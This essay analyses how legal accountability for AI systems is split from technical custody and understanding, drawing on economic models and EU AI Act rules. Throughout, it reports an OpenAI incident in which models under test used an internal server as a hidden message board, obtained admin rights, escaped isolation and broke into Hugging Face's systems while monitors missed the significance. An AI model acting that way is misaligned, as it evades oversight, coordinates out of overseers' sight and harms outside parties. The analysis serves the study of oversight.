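# The gap between those legally accountable for AI systems and those who understand them

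## Who answers for an AI system and who holds it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and many organisations that use it, name people to answer for their systems. Some are executives who approve a model's risks, some run safety testing, and some are a company's legal contact in a country where it has no office. Other people, mostly engineers, train the models, run them and keep their records. Large organisations routinely divide work this way, often on purpose. With AI systems, this division makes it unclear whether the people who answer for a system could tell that it was going wrong.

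One example of this division is the on-call job at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where staff respond to alerts from the research systems. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In July, models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in also describes the June alert. OpenAI has since given staff paged by its monitors the option to end an experiment themselves.

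At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the comparable decision is based on a written report. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), which contains its rules for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. An engineer on call can read a log and can now halt a run, whereas the officer can hold up a whole model but relies mostly on what other people have written. Economists would say that such an officer has formal authority and may or may not have real authority.

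### Accountability, custody and understanding

A person or body is legally accountable for an AI system if a law, regulator or court can require them to answer for it, whether or not a penalty follows. Technical custody is access to and control over a model, its logs, its test results and the means to change or stop it. Technical understanding is the skill to interpret what custody gives access to. A person can have any one of these without the others.

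A compliance firm in Dublin that represents an overseas developer before European regulators can be accountable for the developer's model even if nobody at the firm can run it or understand its test results.

OpenAI's responders in June had custody of the models and understood much of what they were doing. They had already worked out that the models were using an internal software server as an improvised message board and a route into the network, but they seem to have missed how much this mattered. OpenAI now writes that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from several specialist teams, including security and alignment (the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend).

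Outside experts usually understand an AI system without having custody of it. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor, all well able to interpret what they saw, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The models had started leaving one another messages in May and had obtained administrator rights on the internal server on 26 June, both before that period.

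The person accountable for an AI system can also be someone who understands it. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would be its Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both men can understand a model evaluation. A possible weakness of such appointments is that a founder is judging his own company's products.

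### The posts

A responsibility officer is a named executive who must ensure that a company follows its own safety policy or the law. Anthropic designates its officer from its own staff. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of possible breaches and decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear. The officer normally receives the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, along with internal criticism of it and any outside comments. The listed duties do not include reviewing raw logs or test results, though a scientist in the post may well do so.

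A safety lead is a senior employee who runs risk testing or safety work. The best-known example is OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, advertised the vacancy himself in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity, and warned applicants that the job would be stressful. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the job listing covers the technical strategy and execution of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on the safety of advanced AI at Anthropic, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026).

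Someone in this position would normally see test results before anyone summarizes them for executives, but others make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership.

Posts like this can also change quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By August the company was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

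A local representative is a person or firm that answers to the authorities in a place where the provider has no establishment. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The term in the European Union's AI Act is "authorised representative". The provider picks the representative and sets out the job in a written mandate. The representative mostly holds a file, mainly the technical documentation that regulators may ask for, and gets anything more only if the provider is willing to share it.

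Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, have counterparts to these posts, usually at a greater distance from the model because a supplier holds it:

- A chief AI officer oversees an organisation's use of AI as a whole. In US federal agencies the head of the agency makes the appointment. The officer typically sees an inventory of systems and assessments of their likely effects, much of it resting on what suppliers have disclosed.
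- The person assigned to human oversight watches a particular system at work. The deployer chooses this person, often from the staff who already use the tool. He or she sees the system's outputs and its instructions for use, and can usually overrule an output or stop relying on the tool, but cannot look inside the model.
- A clinical safety officer, a post in England's National Health Service and among its software suppliers, is a clinician who judges whether a health IT product is safe to use. The hospital or the supplier makes the appointment. The officer works from a log of known hazards and a written safety case.

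### Why organisations keep the roles apart

Regulators and courts need someone they can identify and reach. An official in Brussels cannot easily question an engineer in San Francisco, and would not know which of several hundred engineers to ask for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues more generally in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that when a large organisation fails, investigators often cannot match the size of the harm to anything that any individual did. He therefore proposes that organisations appoint particular people in advance to monitor their structure and correct its defects, so that after the next failure "we will know whom to blame". He concedes the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

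Independence is another reason, since few people would let the team that built a model be the only judge of whether it is safe. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he recognises that it is hard to be both, because people learn about an organisation largely by working inside it and from friends there who pass on information. Anthropic sets similar requirements for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have significant experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, and they may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The field is so small that probably few people meet all these conditions.

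Secrecy also limits who can check a risk assessment. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete Risk Reports with all staff holding regular clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, on the grounds that some information is material to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the report, still sees all of it, but fewer colleagues are able to tell the officer if it is wrong. Anthropic also recommends that, for the most capable future systems, all AI companies adopt controls that bind even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, because a malicious insider with full access could do enormous damage. The safety reasons for keeping custody away from a company's leaders therefore get stronger as models improve.

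### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Scholars were writing about mismatches between blame and control long before current AI systems existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He proposed asking whether each official helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise, and rejected the usual answers of assigning responsibility by rank or to the whole body. His 2017 essay applies this test to companies. He argues there that ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable and they should have known it. By this standard,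 "nobody told me" is a poor defence for a responsibility officer who signs. The standard determines whether the officer deserves blame, but not whether the officer had much chance of spotting the fault.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they control it, which requires them to know the relevant facts and have a real choice. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual what it will do, and a user who runs it accordingly takes over control and accepts responsibility for the results. This arrangement does not work for machines that keep learning in use. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. He argues that the manufacturer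 cannot justly be blamed, because it could no longer have predicted what the elevators would do. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for it.

He also considers the obvious fix of having a human expert check each output, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects it because the program is meant for places that have no expert. That objection is weaker at an AI company, which employs plenty of experts. Somebody at OpenAI could presumably have stopped the run on 27 June, but the people best placed to do so did not see the need.

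A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. They inferred it from another tank, got it wrong and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the victim and its system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, yet attention soon turned to the safety driver.

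Elish limits the idea to cultural blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, where press reports blamed the computer. The operators she describes sit at the controls, so the idea fits a deployer's human overseer well. It fits a responsibility officer less well, because an officer who can refuse a launch has a power those operators lacked. The idea fits much better if that power exists only in the job description.

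### What counts as catching a failure

Catching a failure means noticing a fault and acting on it before it does serious harm, or before an outsider finds it. OpenAI partly caught one on 5 July, when responders discovered that the models had administrator-level control of the internal server. They took the server offline and revoked the credentials the models had been using. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day models had reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. By either standard OpenAI missed this more serious failure, although its staff had dealt with a closely related one a week earlier.

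It takes more for the accountable person to catch a problem than for the engineers to catch it, because a warning sign must exist, reach that person, make sense to them and lead to action that works. OpenAI reports that the significance of the models' messages to one another was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response at the time of the July repairs, although an internal team had observed some of that activity in May.

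Several kinds of evidence bear on how often people in these posts succeed. Laws and company policies establish what an officer is entitled to see and stop, and economic theory predicts what happens when staff know more than the person who signs, but neither shows how often officers catch problems. Statistical studies can compare firms with and without strong risk or compliance officers, but a firm that appoints a strong officer may be more careful in other ways too. In experiments, researchers can plant faults and see exactly which ones the overseers miss, though the setting is artificial. Surveys and inspections are better at revealing whether post-holders have the time, training and access that the job needs. Case reports come closest to showing how officers perform in practice, but they probably over-represent misses, because a company has little reason to publish an account of a failure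 that an officer quietly stopped.

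## What theory predicts when the person who signs knows less than the staff

The chance that an accountable person catches a failure is the product of the chances of the four steps involved, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(catch) = P(sign exists) × P(reaches the officer, given that) × P(understood, given both) × P(acted on with effect, given all three)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of failures leave a warning sign, 40% of those signs reach the officer, the officer understands half of what arrives, and 80% of what the officer understands leads to effective action. The officer then catches 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about one failure in seven. Training that gave the officer perfect understanding would double this to 0.288. Improving the reporting channel so that 80% of signs arrive would have the same effect, and either reform alone would still leave 71% of failures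 uncaught. In this example, even an officer who understood every sign that arrived and always acted effectively would catch only 36% of failures, because the rest leave no sign or leave one that never reaches the officer.

In practice, changing one step often changes another. If staff send the officer twice as many alerts, the extra ones may be more obscure, and the officer has less time for each. If this lowers the share the officer understands from 50% to 30%, doubling the alerts raises the catch rate only from 14.4% to 17.3%. An officer with a scientific background will probably ask for things that nobody would have thought to send, so expertise can improve what information the officer receives as well as how well the officer interprets it.

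### Who really decides

Whether a sign reaches the officer depends partly on what the staff gain by passing it on. The standard economic treatment, Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects are bad enough that neither person would pick one blindly. Both put in effort to investigate. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α measures how far their interests coincide. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering,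 and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one.

An informed superior picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves what he proposes, because on average it beats doing nothing and she might choose something worse by herself. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. Before effort costs, her expected gain is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If a responsibility officer is properly informed about 10% of decisions, her staff are informed about 80%, and their interests coincide with hers 60% of the time, her expected gain with B set to 1 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.532. The staff in effect decide 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8), the officer decides 10%, and in the remaining 18% nobody knows enough to proceed. In the two-project version, the officer approves something other than her best option in about 29% of all cases, without knowing which ones. If interests coincided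 perfectly, her gain would rise to 0.82 even though she knew no more. At an AI company, interests might diverge because of launch dates, equity or curiosity about what a model can do.

Several ordinary conditions shift real authority further down. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation always overloads its superiors somewhat, because overloaded superiors can credibly promise not to interfere. When a product will soon be obsolete, a full investigation would take too long, so the superior makes a cursory check or none. A subordinate may therefore gain by submitting a project late if the superior would dislike it, although a superior who expects this will examine late projects more closely. Oversight can also weaken when several superiors share its benefits, because each is tempted to leave the checking to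 the others.

### What closer checking costs

If the officer checks more to make up for knowing less, subordinates in the model have less reason to find things out, because they expect to be overruled more often. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the staff's effort is proportional to their chance of being left to decide.

| Officer informed | Staff informed | Gain if interests coincide 60% of the time | Gain if they coincide 90% of the time |
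|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.532 | 0.748 |
| 30%, if staff effort did not change | 80% | 0.636 | 0.804 |
| 30%, once staff effort falls | 62% | 0.561 | 0.692 |

When the officer's and staff's interests diverge moderately, most of the benefit of tripling her knowledge disappears once the staff respond. Tripling it leaves her worse off than before if their interests are closely aligned, even without counting her own time.

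This result applies only to work in which someone has to discover the right action. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with situations where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes. There, more checking makes people behave better. AI safety work includes both kinds of task. Everyone knows in advance that a team should run required tests, keep its logs and report breaches, so an officer loses little by checking these closely. Working out whether an odd pattern in a model's behaviour matters is closer to discovery, and heavy-handed review could lead staff to look for fewer such patterns.

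In the model, staff can also gain by keeping quiet. If a subordinate shares early information that makes his superior's own investigation easier, she is more likely to become informed and choose for herself. He gains from that only if her favourite project is worth more to him, on average, than his own chance of discovering and getting the project he wants. In the example above, her choice gives him 60% of his best outcome, whereas his own investigation succeeds 80% of the time, so he does better by saying nothing. The more capable the staff, the less they gain by informing a superior who disagrees with them. In the basic model, a subordinate whose decisions nobody can overrule always benefits from a better-informed superior.

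The people in the model care only about their private benefits, whereas many members of AI safety teams took the job because they want problems exposed. The model therefore doesn't describe those teams accurately, but it does show that a reporting channel can fail without anyone lying or breaking a rule.

### When penalties make people look

The law can change these incentives by punishing someone when things go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the usual economic principle from Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law: liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any that face no liability will do too little. The same work argues that current law gets this wrong for AI agents, because the person who approves an agent's final action can be held liable, while whoever designed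 the faulty memory or retrieval component behind the mistake cannot. A responsibility officer may well be able to stop a reckless launch at lower cost than anyone else, but is much less likely to have that advantage in finding a fault in a log.

Penalties can also discourage people from looking for misconduct. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) describe a firm that must pay a fine F for each employee offence the authorities detect. Without monitoring, five employees offend and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, three offend, but the firm's records help the authorities detect half of the offences, so it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm will therefore not monitor, and a bigger fine would not change that, because it raises both expected fines in the same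 proportion.

The solution is to penalise firms for failing to monitor. Suppose that the fine is twice the cost of monitoring and that a firm which monitors properly pays no fine. A firm that does nothing still expects to pay one fine, while a firm that monitors spends half that amount on monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman ultimately favour a mixture, in which firms that carry out their duties face a reduced penalty rather than none, because a firm that escaped liability would have too little reason to limit risky activities or prevent offences.

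Their analysis concerns firms, and they leave penalties on individual managers for separate treatment, but much of the reasoning seems to apply to a named officer too. An officer who faces punishment for every failure that comes to light has a reason not to commission a test, since the test may prevent some failures but leaves a dated record of the others. Punishing an officer for skipping a required check doesn't discourage testing in this way.

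Arlen and Kraakman distinguish between policing and preventive measures. Policing measures, such as monitoring and investigation, raise the chance of detecting an offence. Preventive measures, such as requiring a gatekeeper's approval, make the offence harder to commit. Approval requirements need not create evidence against the firm, so liability for every offence encourages firms to adopt them even where it discourages investigation. At an AI company, liability for every offence might leave an officer willing to block a launch but reluctant to order an inquiry into a model already in use.

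Spamann (2015), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, argues that some personal liability would improve the incentives of directors and managers if litigation cost nothing. Courts make mistakes, but share prices and accounts are also imperfect measures of how well someone did the job, and pay based on several imperfect measures works better than pay based on one. Liability for the whole loss would be a bad idea because a single decision at a large company can lose billions, so even a diligent person would either refuse the post or demand a great deal of money to take it. A cap avoids this. Virginia, for example, limits what directors and officers owe their company and its shareholders to the greater of $100,000 or the past year's cash pay, unless the misconduct was wilful or they knowingly broke the law.

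Spamann thinks it plausible that the cost of litigation outweighs its benefit for ordinary decisions at listed companies. He sees a better case for liability where other measures of performance are poor. Safety work fits that description fairly well, because a share price contains little information about a disaster that has not happened yet. The case for liability also depends on whether courts can tell a careful model evaluation from a careless one, and it is unclear that many could.

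Penalties and rewards can also affect the flow of information directly. In a model by Angelucci and Han, the best policy gives partial amnesty to employers whose staff report incriminating evidence before an accident, because employers then encourage their staff to report. Without some protection of this sort, companies may bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, cites signs that this happens in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

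### Compliance for show

A penalty for failing to monitor works only if a court or regulator can recognise real monitoring. Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that they usually cannot. US law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. But a company can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and outsiders struggle to judge whether it works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the rules can therefore reduce its liability with a code of conduct and a training course. Honest companies have to adopt the same measures, whether or not they help, because the penalty for lacking them is harsh.

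Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations, and she does not regard all compliance as a sham, so her disagreement with Arlen and Kraakman is narrower than it first appears. They say that even a badly specified duty to monitor will induce some monitoring, whereas she thinks it may induce mainly paperwork. Who is right about AI depends on whether an outsider can check the work. A regulator can establish fairly easily that a developer ran a particular test on a particular date, but much less easily that the test could have found the problem.

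The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a related conclusion without assuming that anybody was trying to cheat. Her 1992 article on symbolic structures, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, concerns US civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the term meant and how to measure compliance. Organisations in that position tend to create visible offices and procedures, which demonstrate attention to the law whether or not they change conduct. A law that requires a developer to manage "systemic risk" leaves similar room for interpretation, and appointing a responsibility officer is one of the most visible responses.

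Deployers face a version of this problem as buyers. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that decides how easy to make its system to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability. The vendor meets that standard and goes no further, since making the system easier to audit would only raise its expected penalties. The customer can monitor the system after buying it, but evidence of a fault is worth less to a customer who cannot afford to switch. Such a customer monitors less, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and spends less on reducing harm.

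In their worked example, harm has a 60% chance if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor's efforts reduce this only to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%. Adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero, even though the customer then does no monitoring. The figures are illustrative, and the last case assumes an audit regime as strong as certain detection. They still suggest that a hospital's safety officer who never looks at the supplier's system may be responding sensibly to having no leverage, and that more training would do little to change that.

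### An officer who only asks for evidence

There is a serious argument that the person who signs does not need to understand the system. An officer who can demand evidence, and refuse to sign until it arrives, can make the people who understand the system explain it. Courts already treat company managers roughly this way. Engert and Goldluecke, in their work on managers' liability, describe how Delaware judges ask whether managers considered "all material information reasonably available to them", and are lenient even about that. If they did consider it, the courts do not review the decision itself.

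Aghion and Tirole concede part of this argument in a footnote. Their uninformed superior approves everything because, in the basic model, the subordinate's favourite project never harms her. If one of the plausible projects would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and the subordinate can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. This surely describes a dangerous AI model better. Suppose that a faulty launch would do fifty times as much harm as a sound launch would do good. The officer should then sign only if the chance of a fault is below about 2%, and an officer who has no idea what the chance is should refuse.

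An officer who knows less than the staff can still learn a lot by being sceptical about what they leave out. Suppose the officer knows a model should have gone through five tests but receives only four results. If staff could easily have shown a good result on the fifth, the officer can assume that it was bad. Staff who expect this will hand over everything except the very worst results, and the officer will draw the right conclusion from those gaps too. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker who reasons this way may not need competing sources of information, provided they know the relevant variables and what the informants want. For someone less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough by itself, but it can substitute for knowledge if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

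That is an argument for giving the officer opposing advice, for example from a team whose job is to find reasons against a launch. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies these theories to AI systems that advise managers, draws the same lesson from later work by Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont. Advocates report selectively, but competition between them limits the damage because the losing side can appeal. Anthropic does a mild version of this by sending its officer internal criticism along with the Risk Report.

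The argument works well for dangers that already have a test. It is weaker when the evidence is an engineer's opinion, because the officer cannot verify the opinion, only decide whether to trust it. It hardly applies to dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's responders saw the models' improvised message board in June but did not recognize how much it mattered. An officer with a good checklist and an absolute veto would have had no reason to ask about it.

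### The missing numbers

None of these models uses data from an AI company, so nobody can derive from them what share of warning signs reaches Anthropic's officer, how often OpenAI's leaders and engineers want the same thing, or how much less effort staff make when someone checks their work. Sometimes even the direction of an effect depends on these missing values. For example, Aghion and Tirole find that making it harder for the superior to investigate may leave her better or worse off.

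They also discuss measuring real authority by questionnaire, by looking at whom past decisions favoured, by finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over, or by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. For a responsibility officer, the count of overrulings would be the easiest to collect, but they warn that it needs correcting for self-censorship. An officer who has never refused a launch may simply approve whatever she is given, or staff may hold back any launch she would reject for fear of refusal.

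## What the law asks of named officers and local representatives

Most of the laws and codes that require a named officer or local representative specify who must hold the post and which documents the holder must keep or publish. They are much vaguer about what the holder must know, and few guarantee access to test results or the means to stop a model. A law could give an officer the power to demand evidence about a model and to refuse to sign without it.

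### Four jobs in the EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed rules for executives inside AI companies are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. The Code's safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced ones, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules, according to their statement in the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

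Under Commitment 8 of the chapter, companies divide responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- Oversight is supervision of how the company assesses and reduces its risks. It normally goes to a board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or to an independent council.
- Ownership is the management of the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It goes to executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, and they can hand parts of it to managers below them.
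- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them, which includes carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive has this job, for example a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

Under the Code, a company that meets a list of conditions is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. One condition is that the executive who monitors risk is not also responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. A company that fails a condition can still argue that its arrangements are clear enough. In 2024 Anthropic appointed its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer. That would fit poorly with the condition if he were also the company's only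 risk monitor, but Anthropic could name another executive for that job. Smaller companies need only assign the monitoring to one executive, who may have other duties.

This division protects against conflicts of interest but does little to prevent ignorance. The head of research, who probably knows the models best, owns the risks, and someone further from the work does the checking. Commitment 8 does not require the checker to have a technical background.

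Measure 8.2 partly makes up for this. Boards and top managers must oversee the allocation of suitable resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, to everyone with one of the four jobs. Computing power matters because rerunning a test on a large model can take a lot of it, and a monitor who has none must rely on the research team's results. But the company judges what is suitable. The measure does not list any records the monitor is entitled to open, and nothing in Commitment 8 lets the monitor halt a training run or block a launch.

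The Code is far more specific about what the regulator receives. By the time a model goes on the market, a company that has signed the Code must give its full report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. On request, it must also supply detailed accounts of the model's architecture and test results. An officer can presumably see all of this, since colleagues wrote it, but the Code leaves the officer's access up to the company.

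Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against employees who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. A company does not have to show all of these. According to the Code's recitals, which explain its purpose, information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the company knows of the incident. Signatories therefore promise to set up ways of recording it in advance. Better records might have helped OpenAI's leaders understand sooner what the models' messages to one another meant.

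Signing the Code is voluntary. Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign and that Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, but it doesn't require them to put a particular executive in charge.

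### What a local representative must do

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there. Article 22 of the AI Act applies this rule to high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Article 54 applies it to general-purpose models. A provider of a free, open-source model with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) needs no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

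The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out the representative's tasks for high-risk systems, nearly all of which a competent lawyer could do without ever using the system. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and a declaration that the system conforms to EU law, and that it has carried out an appropriate conformity assessment. The representative keeps these papers available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the representative supplies the information needed to show that the system complies, and cooperates in any action the authority takes to reduce the system's risks.

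Article 54 looks similar but requires more. The representative must verify that the provider has met all its obligations under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model adequately against theft and attack. To verify that protection properly, a representative would have to know how the provider secures the model's weights, which few companies would want to tell an outside firm. The article requires only verification, so the Future of Life Institute's summary overstates the duty when it describes the representative as responsible for ensuring that the model meets EU rules.

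A representative may still hold a good deal of technical material. For a systemic-risk model, the documentation must include a detailed account of the provider's evaluations and their results. A trained reader could learn from it which dangers the provider had and had not tested for.

Neither article gives the representative access to the model or a right to question the engineers. Article 22 mentions the system's automatic logs only as something to give an authority, and only if the provider controls them. Article 54 does not mention logs. A provider need not tell its representative when something goes wrong after launch, and it may appoint a firm with no technical staff. The representative cannot order a model off the market. The provider must "enable" the representative to perform its tasks, and a firm could refuse a mandate that did not promise enough access to do the verification honestly,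 though it would be less able to insist on this if it badly wanted the client.

A representative's strongest power is to end its mandate. It must do so if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act, and it must immediately explain why to the AI Office or, for a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority. The provider must then find another representative before it can lawfully put a new model on the EU market, and the regulator has a warning from someone who has read the technical documentation.

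The phrase "has reason to consider" prevents a firm from pleading ignorance of incriminating documents that it held but chose not to read. It does not cover facts that never reached the firm. A representative that asks for more documents is more likely to find a reason to resign and lose its fee, so it has a financial incentive to hold few documents. Resignation also ends the firm's contact with the provider just when the regulator most needs information.

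Much therefore depends on the officials who read these files. The Code's drafting chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for following the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office.

### Who pays for an overseas company's breach

Being a local representative has different consequences under other laws that require one. The table compares the AI Act with three other EU laws (the Medical Device Regulation, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the GDPR on data protection) and with South Korea's AI Basic Act.

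| Law | What the representative mainly does | Liability for the overseas company's own breaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 22 | Checks that documents exist and that the provider did a conformity assessment | No express rule |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Checks documents and whether the provider has met its obligations | No express rule |
| Medical Device Regulation | Checks documents, with a qualified compliance expert available at all times | Yes, for defective devices, jointly with a manufacturer that has broken its obligations |
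| Digital Services Act | Deals with the authorities on the platform's behalf | Yes |
| GDPR | Deals with regulators and the public, and keeps records of data processing | No, according to the High Court in London |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Files safety reports and checks that documents are current and accurate | No, and the overseas company answers for the representative's breaches |

A case brought in London by a businessman, Sansó Rondón, shows what the GDPR requires of local representatives. He objected to his profile in a database that an American company, World Compliance, runs to help subscribers comply with anti-money-laundering laws. He sued the company's UK representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, for erasure of his data and compensation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim on 28 May 2021 (Law Gazette, *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd*, 2021).

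The judge accepted that representatives do more than pass on correspondence. A passage quoted in EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative* calls the role "an enriched one, active rather than passive". But she reasoned that making representatives liable for everything would in effect require overseas companies to bring their whole liability into the country before they could lawfully process anyone's data, which the GDPR's wording did not support. 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* identifies the best evidence for liability, a recital stating that representatives should face enforcement proceedings when the company they represent does not comply. She found the recital too weak to create a liability that the GDPR's articles left out.

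Her practical objection matters more for AI. Pinsent Masons' *Data reps not liable for actions of data controllers, says UK judge* quotes her as saying that full liability would require remedies involving "direct access to and operations on the personal data", which the law did not give representatives. An AI Act representative has no access to the model either, so a court might well decide that the representative cannot be liable for failing to correct it. The decision does not bind EU courts, and Rondón appealed. JD Supra reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in early 2022.

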